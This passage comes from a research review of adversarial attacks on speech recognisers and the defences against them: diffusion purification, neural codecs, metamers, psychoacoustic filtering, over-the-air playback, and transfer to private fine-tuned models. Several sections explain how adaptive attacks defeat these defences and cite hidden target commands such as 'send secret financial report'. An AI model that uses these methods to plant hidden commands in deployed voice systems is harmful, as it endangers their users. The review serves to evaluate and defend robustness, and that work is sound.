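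That is a real disadvantage for the attacker, but it may be smaller than it looks. At 29 decibels, the attack on mel inversion produced the target phrase for only 34% of the clips even before the alteration, although a much quieter perturbation was enough for every clip without WaveGuard. The search evidently had trouble satisfying both parts of the loss, and a better search might succeed at a lower volume. The adaptive attack also always aimed at a chosen phrase, whereas someone who only wants an unreliable transcript could look for any two wrong transcripts that agree.

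### Rebuilding the sound with a diffusion model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, use an alteration that relies on a second neural network. Their system, AudioPure, first mixes the attacked clip with random noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x' + √(1 − a) · z

The number a is slightly below 1. If a is 0.9999, the clip keeps almost its full size and the noise has a typical size of 0.01. For speech with a typical size of 0.1 and a perturbation of 0.001, the noise is 20 decibels below the speech but has a hundred times the power of the perturbation. A diffusion model trained to turn noisy recordings into clean ones then removes the noise in small steps. Because it was trained on ordinary recordings, it tends to rebuild the speech but not the perturbation. The cleaned waveform goes to an ordinary keyword classifier, which needs no retraining.

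Wu and colleagues report up to 20% higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. Their adaptive attack computes gradients through the entire cleaning process, and they also tested attacks that average over the random noise. These tests are much more serious than the one applied to Subramanian and colleagues' clips. But the attacks are still the developers' own, so the result is an upper limit on robust accuracy that a stronger attack could lower.

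AudioPure also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a clip and uses the votes to calculate a certified radius. The guarantee covers only perturbations whose total energy is within that radius. Wu and colleagues report that AudioPure's certified accuracy was over 5% higher than the other methods they compared.

A correct label recovered with AudioPure is harder to interpret than one recovered by adding noise. AudioPure's diffusion model contains a lot of information about speech and may fill in details that the noise covered. Some of the recognition could therefore happen in the diffusion model, which would make the correct label weak evidence about the classifier.

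### Neural codecs and the strength of the attack

A neural codec compresses sound with a learned encoder and rebuilds it with a learned decoder. In between, it replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a list called a codebook. Each additional codebook encodes the error left by the previous ones. A codec with few codebooks discards a lot of detail, perhaps including the perturbation. Adding codebooks preserves both the speech and the perturbation more accurately.

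Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed attacked LibriSpeech clips through three such codecs before transcribing them. The attack, projected gradient descent, took no account of the codec and could change each sample by at most 0.001, where 1 is the maximum amplitude. These are the word error rates in per cent:

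| Alteration | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9 | 5.2 |

Without an attack or a codec, the error rates were 5.3% and 3.9%, so the neural codecs undid most of the damage. MP3 and Opus, two conventional codecs, left wav2vec 2.0 with a higher error rate than the attack alone did. An intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest error rate.

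Prescott and colleagues then used a standard adaptive attack. A tiny change in a vector usually leaves its nearest codebook entry the same, so a codec has no useful gradient. The attack therefore computes its gradients as if the codec's output were identical to its input. With a limit of 0.005, five times the earlier limit, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with each neural codec.

That result is suspicious because an attacker who knows about the codec can always ignore it, so a good adaptive attack can't be weaker than one that ignores the codec. Yet this one did less damage with a larger perturbation. It evidently failed to find perturbations that exist, which is a case of gradient masking.

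Their stronger attack replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries, in which closer entries e_j count more:

weight of e_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−‖r − e_k‖² / τ)

Here r is the value to encode. If r is 1.4 and the codebook contains only 1 and 2, the real codec outputs 1, and it still outputs 1 if r rises to 1.41. With τ = 1, the average is about 1.45 and rises smoothly with r, so the attack has a gradient to follow. With τ = 0.1, the average is about 1.12, closer to the codec's real output. The attack gradually lowers τ during the search, and the final test uses the real codec.

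This attack caused much higher error rates for codecs with a small or intermediate number of codebooks, and it largely removed the advantage of an intermediate number. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ, so a better-tuned attack might raise error rates further. They conclude that the apparent benefit of a codec depends on the attack used to test it. The word error rates in the table are accurate for an attacker who doesn't know about the codec, but they would be a poor basis for choosing a codec to resist an attacker who does.

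### Attacking the clip again

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) recovers the original label by attacking the clip a second time. If the classifier outputs "go" for the attacked clip, the method lowers the score for "go" until another label scores highest, and takes that label as the original. It doesn't require the correct label in advance.

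The method works because many attacks end just past the decision boundary. In the earlier example, where "go" scored 4.1 and "stop" scored 4.0, slightly lowering the score for "go" makes "stop" the top label again.

The test used 1,000 clips of ten spoken commands, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Across five white-box attacks, the method returned the original label for 97.9% to 100% of the clips. A useful further check would be to count how often the correct label already had the second-highest score. If it nearly always did, the new attack would add very little.

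The method assumes that a detector has already identified the clip as attacked. On an ordinary clip, it would change a correct label to a wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the method. Such an attacker could push the clip well past the boundary or next to a third label, and their image experiments suggest that this would defeat the method. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 96% of labels after a single-step attack aimed at the model's second choice, but only 12% after one aimed at its fifth.

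The image experiments also show that the original label can return while the perturbation is still there. One black-box attack on CIFAR-10 changes a few pixels by a large amount. The second attack's perturbation was less than a hundredth of the size of the first and almost exactly perpendicular to it, so it removed almost none of the first perturbation, but the original label returned for 91% of the images.

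### What a returned label proves

A clip with a quiet perturbation still contains the original sound almost unchanged. Recovering the original label therefore requires only an alteration that disrupts the perturbation but leaves enough of the speech for the model to recognise.

Recovering the original label shows that the attack was fragile and that the model can classify the altered clip correctly, but not what the model represented during the attack. Suppose two keyword classifiers both output "go" for an attacked recording of "stop". In one, every layer still represents "stop" and only the readout is wrong, while in the other, that representation is gone by the second layer. Adding a little noise disrupts the perturbation, and both classifiers output "stop" because both recognise ordinary recordings of the word, so the recovery experiment can't distinguish them.

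A failed recovery is just as ambiguous. The alteration may have damaged the speech, as resampling to 8 kHz often did, or the attacker may have designed the attack to withstand it. In either case, the model could still have represented the original word internally.

Morimoto and colleagues' method comes closest to measuring how the classifier handled the attacked clip, because it changes the clip so little. If "stop" returns after a tiny change meant to lower the score for "go", the two scores were probably still close during the attack. But a near tie, like the probability left on the original label, may only reflect where the attack stopped.

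To find out what the model detected in an attacked clip, a researcher has to take measurements from the run in which the attack succeeds. One way is to train a probe on the model's internal vectors for ordinary clips, then apply it to the vectors for the attacked clip, with no further changes to the audio. If the probe works equally well on clips whose original labels can be recovered and on clips whose labels can't, the recovery rate is a poor guide to how much information survives the attack.

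Researchers can also run the recovery experiment inside the model. They let the classifier process the attacked clip up to some layer, add random noise to that layer's vectors, and run the remaining layers on the result. The noise contains no information about the word, so if the label "stop" returns much more often for attacked recordings of "stop" than for attacked recordings of other words, something that distinguishes them must have survived up to that layer in a form the later layers can use. As with probes, the attack should use the same universal perturbation for every clip. If "stop" doesn't return, a probe might still detect it, since the information could be there in a form the later layers can't use.

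## Sounds that a model treats as the same and people do not

A model may treat two sounds as the same although people hear them as completely different. An attack finds the opposite mismatch, in which people treat two sounds as the same and the model labels them differently. Attack experiments rarely reveal the first kind because attackers try to stay close to the original recording.

Suppose one stage of a keyword classifier keeps only the average energy in each frequency band over the whole clip. A recording of "stop" and the same recording played backwards have practically the same averages, so they produce the same vector at this stage. The later stages receive only this vector, so if the classifier outputs "stop" for one clip, it also does so for the other, though a listener would hardly recognise the word in the backwards clip.

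### Turning noise into a metamer

A model metamer is a synthesised sound that a model treats as the same as a natural one, but people do not. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather, McDermott and two other researchers introduced model metamers in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used them to test two speech networks and several variants of them in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

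Their software runs a recording through the model and stores the activations A at one stage. It then feeds in faint white noise, computes the activations A' at the same stage, and uses the gradient to change the noise so that this number falls:

‖A − A'‖ / ‖A‖

The model's weights stay fixed. After 24,000 steps, the stage should respond almost identically to the altered noise and to the recording. Later stages, including the one that outputs the word, depend only on what this stage passes on, so they should too. Earlier stages may respond quite differently.

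The metamer search starts from noise and changes it to make its activations match those of the recording, whereas an attack starts from the recording and changes it to alter the model's output. The search doesn't limit how the result sounds or compare the two waveforms, so if the result still sounds like the recording, the matched stage must have retained enough detail to produce the resemblance.

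Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the recording's better than chance on three measures and the network output the same word for both sounds. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training clips.

A metamer isn't a failure in itself. The sign-flipped clip is a metamer of its original for listeners and for any model that starts from an ordinary spectrogram. Feather and colleagues didn't require a metamer to sound identical to the original. They asked listeners only to identify the word, because a network trained only to recognise words may reasonably ignore the speaker's voice.

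### Two speech networks and 793 words

The two networks, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9, start with a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear, and then use a convolutional network to identify the word. CochResNet50 uses the ResNet50 design, and CochCNN9 has nine stages.

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 two-second clips of clean speech, each with a different word in the middle. Twenty people, recruited online and screened for headphones, heard each excerpt once, either as the natural recording or as a metamer from one of the stages. They typed the middle word, and the response box accepted only 793 words, so random guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. With natural recordings, they did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory version of the task, who identified about 86% of the words.

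Metamers from the late stages of either network sounded like noise, and people recognised far fewer words in them. The networks still recognised these metamers, as the method requires. Across all the standard image and sound networks in the study, people nearly always misidentified late-stage metamers.

Researchers can make metamers for each stage of a model, so they can also use the test to find roughly where the model departs from human hearing. Feather and colleagues applied it to an older model of the auditory system, a bank of filters that respond to patterns in frequency and time. Metamers from the first two stages were fully recognisable, but those made after the model averaged each filter's output over time were not, much as in the example of the backwards clip.

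### What one network ignores, another may not

Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the other networks to test whether the noise-like ones reflect something that any good word recogniser ignores. Metamers that people couldn't recognise were generally hard for the other networks too, with a strong correlation over 144 stages of the auditory models. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, since others do the same task without ignoring it.

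*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this for images. A single metamer made to match late stages of several convolutional networks at once could look natural and recognisable. Metamers made from groups of adversarially trained transformers also looked natural but scored low on recognisability. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs. A search of preprints found no new metamer experiments on hearing from 2024 to 2026, though journals may have published some.

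People might have such peculiarities too. Nobody can synthesise a metamer for an individual listener, because that would require access to the activity and connections of the listener's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design made the networks' metamers more recognisable, so a recognition system need not have such strong peculiarities. That is a good reason to reduce them in models, but it doesn't establish that people have none.

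### Robustness to attack is a different property

Adversarial training was one of the changes that made metamers more recognisable to people. Feather and colleagues trained some networks on adversarial perturbations of the waveform and others on adversarial perturbations of the cochleagram. Waveform training made metamers significantly more recognisable in four of five networks. The exception was a CochResNet50, although another version of it, trained on perturbations half as large, did improve. Cochleagram training helped every network they tried and worked better than waveform training. Random perturbations of the same size didn't bring the same benefit. Even after adversarial training, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable.

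More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 17 auditory networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.63, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks, there was no obvious relationship. A larger comparison of 25 adversarially trained image networks found a correlation of 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant.

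Two image networks were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard version, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That network filters its signals before discarding samples, which prevents false patterns from appearing. The other starts with a block that imitates the visual cortex and adds noise during training. The improvement was mainly in the first network's intermediate stages, and its final stages changed little.

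The two tests check different requirements for a recording x:

- Robustness: the model gives the label of x to every sound that people can't distinguish from x.
- The metamer test: people give the label of x to every sound that the model can't distinguish from x at the chosen stage.

Adversarial robustness and passing the metamer test do not imply each other. A broken classifier that outputs "stop" for every sound never changes its label under attack, but all sounds are metamers of one another at its output. A model that stores the whole waveform passes the metamer test at that stage, because only the original recording produces the same stored waveform, yet an attack could still fool a badly designed readout. Passing the metamer test is therefore not very informative on its own, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge.

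### High accuracy, low fidelity

Researchers usually measure label accuracy on natural recordings. This shows whether a model groups recordings of "stop" together and separates them from recordings of "go", but not which other sounds it puts in the same group. A network can label every natural recording correctly and still label a burst of noise "stop". A model can therefore have high label accuracy and low perceptual fidelity, as the two speech networks do.

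Similarity to brain activity isn't a good substitute for the metamer test either. Feather and colleagues used the activations of their 17 auditory networks to predict brain-scan responses to natural sounds. Over the whole auditory cortex, prediction accuracy had almost no correlation with metamer recognisability (−0.06). In the speech-selective region the correlation was 0.58, but this was not significant after they corrected for testing several regions.

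#### Are metamers too unnatural to matter?

Nobody is likely to record a metamer by accident, so metamers seem unimportant to someone who only wants to know how often a transcription service makes mistakes on ordinary speech. Feather and colleagues note that networks often behave like people in experiments with natural sounds but may behave very differently with other sounds, particularly those derived from the network itself.

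The objection that these sounds are strange is weaker when the claim is that a network hears as people do, because that claim covers strange sounds too. Differences also appear with sounds that were not synthesised from a network. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) tested high-performing recognisers with classic speech-perception experiments designed for people. It concludes that current networks may lack some mechanisms that human listeners have, although one network trained partly on unlabelled speech was relatively similar to people.

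One closely matched noise is enough to establish that the network ignores a difference people hear, though it doesn't show how common such noises are among all the network's metamers. Another version of the objection is that a different search method might find metamers that sound more natural, but that wouldn't undo the result. Some natural-sounding metamers certainly exist, since the original recording matches itself perfectly. For an image network, Feather and colleagues added a penalty that favoured smooth images, which made the metamers more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. They also point out that the equivalent penalty for sound isn't obvious.

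#### Shouldn't a classifier discard detail?

Discarding the speaker's pitch and accent can help a model recognise words. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) found that the vectors for different words overlap in a complicated way in a speech network's early layers and become easier to separate in later ones. Speakers became easier to separate only in a network trained to recognise speakers, not in the networks trained on words or transcription, so each network apparently organised the information its task required.

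But the listeners in the metamer experiment only had to identify the word. A network that discarded everything except what people use to recognise words would pass, even if its metamers all had the same robotic voice. The two speech networks failed because they discarded differences that people need to recognise words, and so treated spoken words the same as sounds in which people could hardly identify a word.

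The objection may still be right about the brain. Feather and colleagues suggest that people might discard little. The brain could represent the word along some directions and the speaker along others, and so recognise the word without merging different recordings into one representation. Networks trained on several tasks at once might do the same, but these two were trained on only one.

### Removing what people cannot hear

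Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, tried to make a speech recogniser more like human hearing before the sound reaches the network. They accepted that attacks would sometimes work but wanted people to be able to hear them. Their system, also called Dompteur, adds two filters to Kaldi. One removes everything below 200 or above 7,000 hertz. The other uses masking thresholds to delete components that people can't hear:

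keep a component only if its level > H + Φ

H is the hearing threshold at that moment and frequency, and Φ is an extra margin in decibels. If H is 40 and Φ is 12, the filter deletes a component at 50 decibels and keeps one at 55. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi on filtered speech so it wouldn't depend on the deleted parts.

The frequency filter alone slightly lowered the word error rate, from 5.90% to 5.55%. Inaudible sound mattered more to the ordinary recogniser, Kaldi, whose error rate rose to 8.74% when the masking filter was applied to the test recordings without retraining. Some of that rise could be due to unfamiliar gaps in the spectrum rather than the loss of useful information. The retrained system had error rates of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

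#### The attacks

Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked 50 clips, aiming for the transcript "send secret financial report". The attacker knew about both filters and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. For each clip, they ran the search with four step sizes and kept the quietest perturbation that succeeded. The last column gives the SNR averaged over 16-millisecond segments, and a negative value means the perturbation is generally stronger than the original.

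| System | Word error rate without attack | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
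| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

They recommend a margin of at least 12 decibels against a white-box attacker. This margin raises the error rate by about a quarter over ordinary Kaldi. Their headline result is that the filters forced attackers to add 24.33 decibels more noise. That figure is the difference between the masked attack on Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 12, so it depends on two successful clips.

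The search scored 0 out of 50, but it must have missed perturbations that work. An attacker with no limit on loudness could cancel the recording and add a spoken version of the command, and Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that replacing the recording would always work. The search sets the gradient to zero for every component that the filter deletes, so the gradient gives no information about whether raising one of them above the cut-off might help. Larger steps also worked much better, succeeding on 43 clips at Φ = 6 compared with 10 for the smallest steps. As with the neural codecs, a smoother approximation of the filter might make the attack stronger.

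The filter can also let an inaudible perturbation through. It deletes components whose total level is inaudible, but it passes small changes to components that people can hear. Suppose the threshold is 40 decibels and a speech component is at 60. Adding a 31-decibel signal in phase with it raises the component to about 60.3, and the filter passes the result even though the added signal is below the threshold. Dompteur therefore gives an attacker far fewer places to hide a perturbation, but its design does not guarantee that attacks become audible, so that claim depends on experiments.

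#### The hearing test

In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of six versions of each recording from 0 to 100. The versions were the original, a masked attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at three margins, and a deliberately worse version. The test used two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose the recordings with the quietest successful attacks at Φ = 12, which favoured the attacker. For speech, only two attacks had succeeded at that margin, so they used both.

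The version that listeners heard explained 82% of the variation in their ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. The versions included the untouched original and a deliberately bad one, so these figures would probably be high even if the attacks on Kaldi and Dompteur sounded equally noisy. Comparing those attacks directly would be more informative. Still, Eisenhofer and colleagues report that listeners could easily distinguish attacks on Dompteur from both ordinary audio and attacks on Kaldi, which is unsurprising because the perturbations were stronger than the speech.

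A recogniser that filters out inaudible sound is closer to people in which sounds it treats as the same. It may still treat noise and speech as the same at a later stage. CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 also start with a stage modelled on the ear, but their late-stage metamers still sounded like noise to people. Metamers for Dompteur would test whether its filters also help with this problem, but nobody seems to have made them.

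### Rebuilding a recording from its embedding

An inversion experiment can test whether late stages retain hardly anything about a sound, as the noise-like metamers might suggest. It tries to rebuild a recording from a model's internal vectors, known as embeddings. Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, did this for four encoders, using five-second clips of music with the vocals removed. VGGish and ConvNeXt are classifiers, CLAP matches sounds with text, and EnCodec is a neural codec.

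They left each encoder unchanged and trained a diffusion model to generate the clip from its embedding. To check whether the result resembled the right recording, they ranked all 26,367 test clips by their similarity to it. The table includes two versions each of CLAP and ConvNeXt, which keep different amounts of detail.

| Embedding | Numbers per clip | Right clip ranked first | Right clip in top ten |
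|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| CLAP, whole clip | 512 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| CLAP, one-second pieces | 2,560 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | about 13,000 | 9.4% | 20.1% |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | about 90,000 | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% | 91.3% |

Guessing among the more than 26,000 clips would rank the right one first about 0.004% of the time, so even VGGish's embeddings contain some information about the particular recording. ConvNeXt was trained only to predict correct labels, but its more detailed embedding was enough to pick out the right clip about a third of the time. Averaging over frequency, a typical last step before a readout, removed much of this information.

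A music-tagging model also gave the original and rebuilt clips many of the same tags, such as genres and instruments. On average, 7.3 of the top ten tags matched for VGGish and 8.5 for EnCodec. Glytsos and McFee don't report the overlap for unrelated clips, which could be fairly high if a few tags are very common, so the ranking test is better evidence.

A reconstruction can fail even when the embedding contains the information. EnCodec's own decoder led to the right clip every time, while the shared diffusion model did so 89.4% of the time, so the diffusion model misses some of what an embedding contains. The experiment also didn't include speech, attacked clips or a formal listening test.

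The same embedding can yield both a good reconstruction and a noise-like metamer. The diffusion model has learned what music sounds like, so it tends to generate a musical sound from among all those that fit the embedding. The metamer search is not biased toward music and may end at noise that fits equally well. An embedding can therefore be detailed enough to distinguish one natural recording from thousands of others, but not from noise.

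## Tests through loudspeakers and on deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far fed audio files directly into a model whose weights the researchers had. A deployed voice assistant receives sound through a microphone, and its maker usually keeps the weights secret. Both conditions make an attack harder, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### What a room does to a perturbation

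Loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies, so part of a perturbation may not reach the recording. The rest arrives directly and then again as echoes from walls and furniture. The microphone also picks up background noise, and the device starts recording at a moment the attacker can't predict.

The *room impulse response* describes the echoes. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. If s is the clip as played, h the impulse response and w the background noise, the recording is

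y_t = Σ_k h_k · s_{t−k} + w_t

Suppose a room adds one echo, which is half as strong as the direct sound and arrives 100 samples later because its path is about two metres longer. In the earlier example, the speech had an average level of 0.05 and the perturbation 0.001, so the echo of the speech has a level of 0.025, 25 times that of the perturbation. A good recogniser can still transcribe ordinary speech with this echo, but the attacker fitted the perturbation to a waveform without it.

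An attacker can prepare for this by simulating many rooms and minimising the average loss:

E_{h,w}[L(f(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), y_target)] + c · ‖δ‖

The star stands for the sum in the first formula. The software can't average over every possible room, so it draws a few impulse responses at each step. A perturbation that has to work in many rooms usually needs to be louder, as Qin and colleagues found with their simulated rooms.

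### Six clips that worked through the air

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma used 615 room impulse responses from existing collections and added white noise during the search. They kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, where they had observed less distortion. They attacked DeepSpeech with two four-second pieces of music, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song, and three short target phrases such as "hello world". They played the clips through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and also broadcast them to a portable FM radio. For each of the six combinations of music and phrase, they found a clip that DeepSpeech transcribed as the exact phrase in all ten loudspeaker playbacks and all ten radio broadcasts.

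The 100% success rate describes selected versions, not the method overall. For each combination, the researchers played about 500 versions from different stages of the search and reported the one with the quietest perturbation among those that worked every time. Luck may explain some of the perfect scores, since a version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

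The perturbations were also loud, with SNRs between 0.2 and 13.4 decibels. At 0.2 decibels, the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music. For every phrase, the pop song needed a quieter perturbation than the cello, perhaps because singing already contains some of the required speech sounds. Without simulated room responses, "hello world" still worked, but only with a perturbation more than twice as powerful as the music. Simulating rooms therefore allowed the perturbation to be about 14 to 16 decibels quieter.

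Yakura and Sakuma surveyed 25 listeners, and between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, depending on the clip. Some compared it to birds in the background or a bad phone connection. Nobody could write down the hidden phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. About half the listeners noticed something in some clips, though Yakura and Sakuma call the clips almost unnoticeable. The survey didn't include unaltered music for comparison, so some listeners might have reported a fault even without the hidden phrase.

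### A few milliseconds of silence

A small shift in timing can defeat an attack even when the audio isn't played through a loudspeaker. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added up to 800 samples of silence (a twentieth of a second) to the start of four clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, then fed the files directly into DeepSpeech. With the added silence, the transcripts differed from the attacker's phrase by up to 30 characters.

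The effect repeated every 320 samples, the distance between the starts of DeepSpeech's frames. The attacker had fitted the perturbation to one particular way of dividing the sound into frames. A shift of 320 samples keeps that division and moves the contents of each frame one frame later, whereas a shift of 160 makes every frame start halfway between two of the old starting points.

In a room, the attacker can't control how the recognizer divides the clip into frames. Sound travels about 2.1 centimetres in the time between two samples, so moving the microphone 3.4 metres shifts the clip by half a frame. Dörr and colleagues found that clips published by Qin and colleagues were also sensitive to such shifts, but the effect repeated every 512 samples, which is Lingvo's frame step. The clips built mainly to survive simulated rooms withstood the shifts much better than those whose alterations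 also had to be hard to hear.

An attacker can reduce the dependence on exact alignment by shifting the clip by a random amount at each step of the search. With this change, three of the four clips produced the exact phrase at every shift tested, and the fourth was wrong by at most one character. The original attack evidently relied on exact alignment only because its loss didn't penalize that reliance. The experiment measured the distance to the attacker's phrase, not to the original sentence, so it doesn't show whether the silence restored what the speaker had said.

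Random shifts weren't enough to make the attack work through a loudspeaker. With the loudspeaker 10 centimetres from the microphone, they reduced the average distance between the transcript and the target phrase from 28 characters to 23, for phrases of 22 to 51 characters. But DeepSpeech also got an average of 18 characters wrong when the researchers played the unaltered recordings. A failed attack is little evidence of robustness if the recogniser can't transcribe ordinary speech under the same conditions.

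### When the simulation doesn't match the office

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* combined simulated rooms, noise and random shifts. A neural network generated new room responses at every step, so the attack couldn't adapt to a small fixed set. The researchers attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser with 50 LibriSpeech clips, then played the results in a small office, half a metre from the microphone. The table shows how often the transcript was exactly "please open the door".

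| Room responses used in the search | Simulated rooms | Real office |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 32 | 14–18% | 0% |
| Fixed set of 128 | 46–48% | 0% |
| New ones at every step | 86% | 0% |
| New ones, with echoes matched to the office | not reported | 8.4% |

For the last row, the researchers tried several ranges of reverberation time (how long echoes take to fade) and kept the one that worked best in the office. Two of the 50 clips then worked in every playback, but most never worked. In the simulations, using a fixed set of responses from one room or from many made little difference, so the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone may matter more than the room.

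The researchers suspect that their simulation left out the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. That is plausible, but clip selection probably also explains much of the difference from Yakura and Sakuma's results. Yakura and Sakuma played hundreds of versions in the real room and kept the ones that worked, while the later study chose its clips in simulation. The later study also hid its phrases in speech rather than music.

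Neither study shows that playing an attack aloud in a room generally stops it from working. Another attack, Metamorph, reportedly worked at distances of up to six metres. The feature-based attack on Whisper, which only had to cause errors, also worked through a loudspeaker.

### Attacking a model without its weights

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* tested how well attacks transfer between models that identify speakers. Untargeted attacks transferred, but they needed perturbations 10 to 100 times as large as those of white-box attacks. One step of the fast gradient sign method transferred better than 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The extra steps apparently fitted the perturbation to details of the first model that the second didn't share, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack had fitted its perturbation to one division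 of the audio into frames.

An attack that produces a chosen transcript should be even harder to transfer between recognisers. The second recogniser may use a different frame step and output word pieces instead of letters, so many of the outputs that the attacker got right on the first model may differ on the second.

#### Changing how a sentence sounds

The attack in *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) queries the target recogniser directly rather than relying on transfer. It makes about 1,150 queries per clip and uses only the transcripts returned. It resynthesises a sentence with different prosody (pitch, rhythm and loudness), rather than adding noise, until the recogniser outputs the chosen phrase.

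The attacks succeeded 84.9% of the time across five recognisers, three of them commercial. The test used 500 recordings with five target phrases each, and some of the phrases replaced only part of the original sentence. Attacks succeeded more often when the target phrase resembled the original in spelling or sound, so the average depends on which phrases the researchers chose.

Yu and colleagues also played attacked clips to four phones in a room of about four by five metres. The attack succeeded 56.8% of the time at 50 centimetres and 30.4% at two metres. Over the same distances, the success rate of an older attack that adds noise fell from 23.6% to 4.7%. They say the newer attack did better because it does not rely on fine changes to individual samples, which the room easily distorts. At two metres, the recognisers transcribed only 56.7% of 117 ordinary clips correctly, so the equipment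 and the room made any speech harder to recognise.

In the listening test, 168 people transcribed clips and rated their quality from 1 to 5:

| Clips | Words wrong | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2% | 3.77 |
| Altered prosody | 4.7% | 3.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 18.8% | 1.89 |

The test used only four clips of each kind, and people judged each clip on its own. They would probably have noticed the different rhythm if they had heard an altered clip next to its original, so the changes are not imperceptible. But the altered clips sound like ordinary speech, which may be enough for an attacker.

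These results suggest poor perceptual fidelity, since people recognise the same sentence in both versions and the recogniser doesn't. The synthesiser might also have introduced faint artefacts that helped the attack. Asking an actor to imitate the altered readings would show whether prosody alone is enough to cause the errors.

#### Private models with public ancestors

Attacks transfer much more easily between closely related models. Many organisations take a public recogniser such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings (fine-tuning) and keep the new weights private. *TransferBreaker* tested untargeted attacks on such models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker used only the public version of each model and never queried the private one. The signal-to-noise ratio was at least 27 decibels.

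The table shows average word error rates in per cent for four recognisers in the three languages.

| How the private model was trained | No attack | Attack built on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial training | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

Keeping the weights secret therefore gave little protection. The researchers report that the attacks still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

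Their defence trains the private model on perturbations built for the public one, sometimes using the gradients of both models. It also adds a penalty to the training loss:

(1/d) · ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_public(x)‖²

Here h is a model's internal representation and d is how many numbers it contains. The penalty keeps the private model's representation of an attacked clip close to the public model's representation of the original. The idea came from the observation that clips whose representations the attack had moved further also tended to have more transcription errors. That correlation doesn't show how much of the sentence someone could still decode from the representation.

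An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to a copy of the public model, using other recordings, and build the attack on that copy. In tests on three recognisers and two languages, attacks built this way raised the defended models' error rates to 37% to 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks built on the public models. The defence helps, but the 27.8% in the table applies only to an attacker who doesn't prepare for it.

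### Did researchers assume too powerful an attacker?

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* argued in 2021 that earlier research had given an "overly pessimistic" picture of audio systems. The researchers, who had banks' voice authentication in mind, thought earlier studies had often let the attacker change the model's input directly and had assumed a passive defender. A real system also processes the sound before it reaches the model, and a defender can inspect or filter it at each stage.

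One attack adds sound only between 7,000 and 8,000 hertz, where people are less likely to notice it. It reduced a speaker identifier's accuracy to 31%. A filter that removed frequencies above 7,000 hertz raised accuracy to 79%, and one that removed frequencies above 6,500 hertz raised it to 92%. Real recording equipment already weakens the highest frequencies, so an experiment without such a filter makes the attack look more dangerous than it is.

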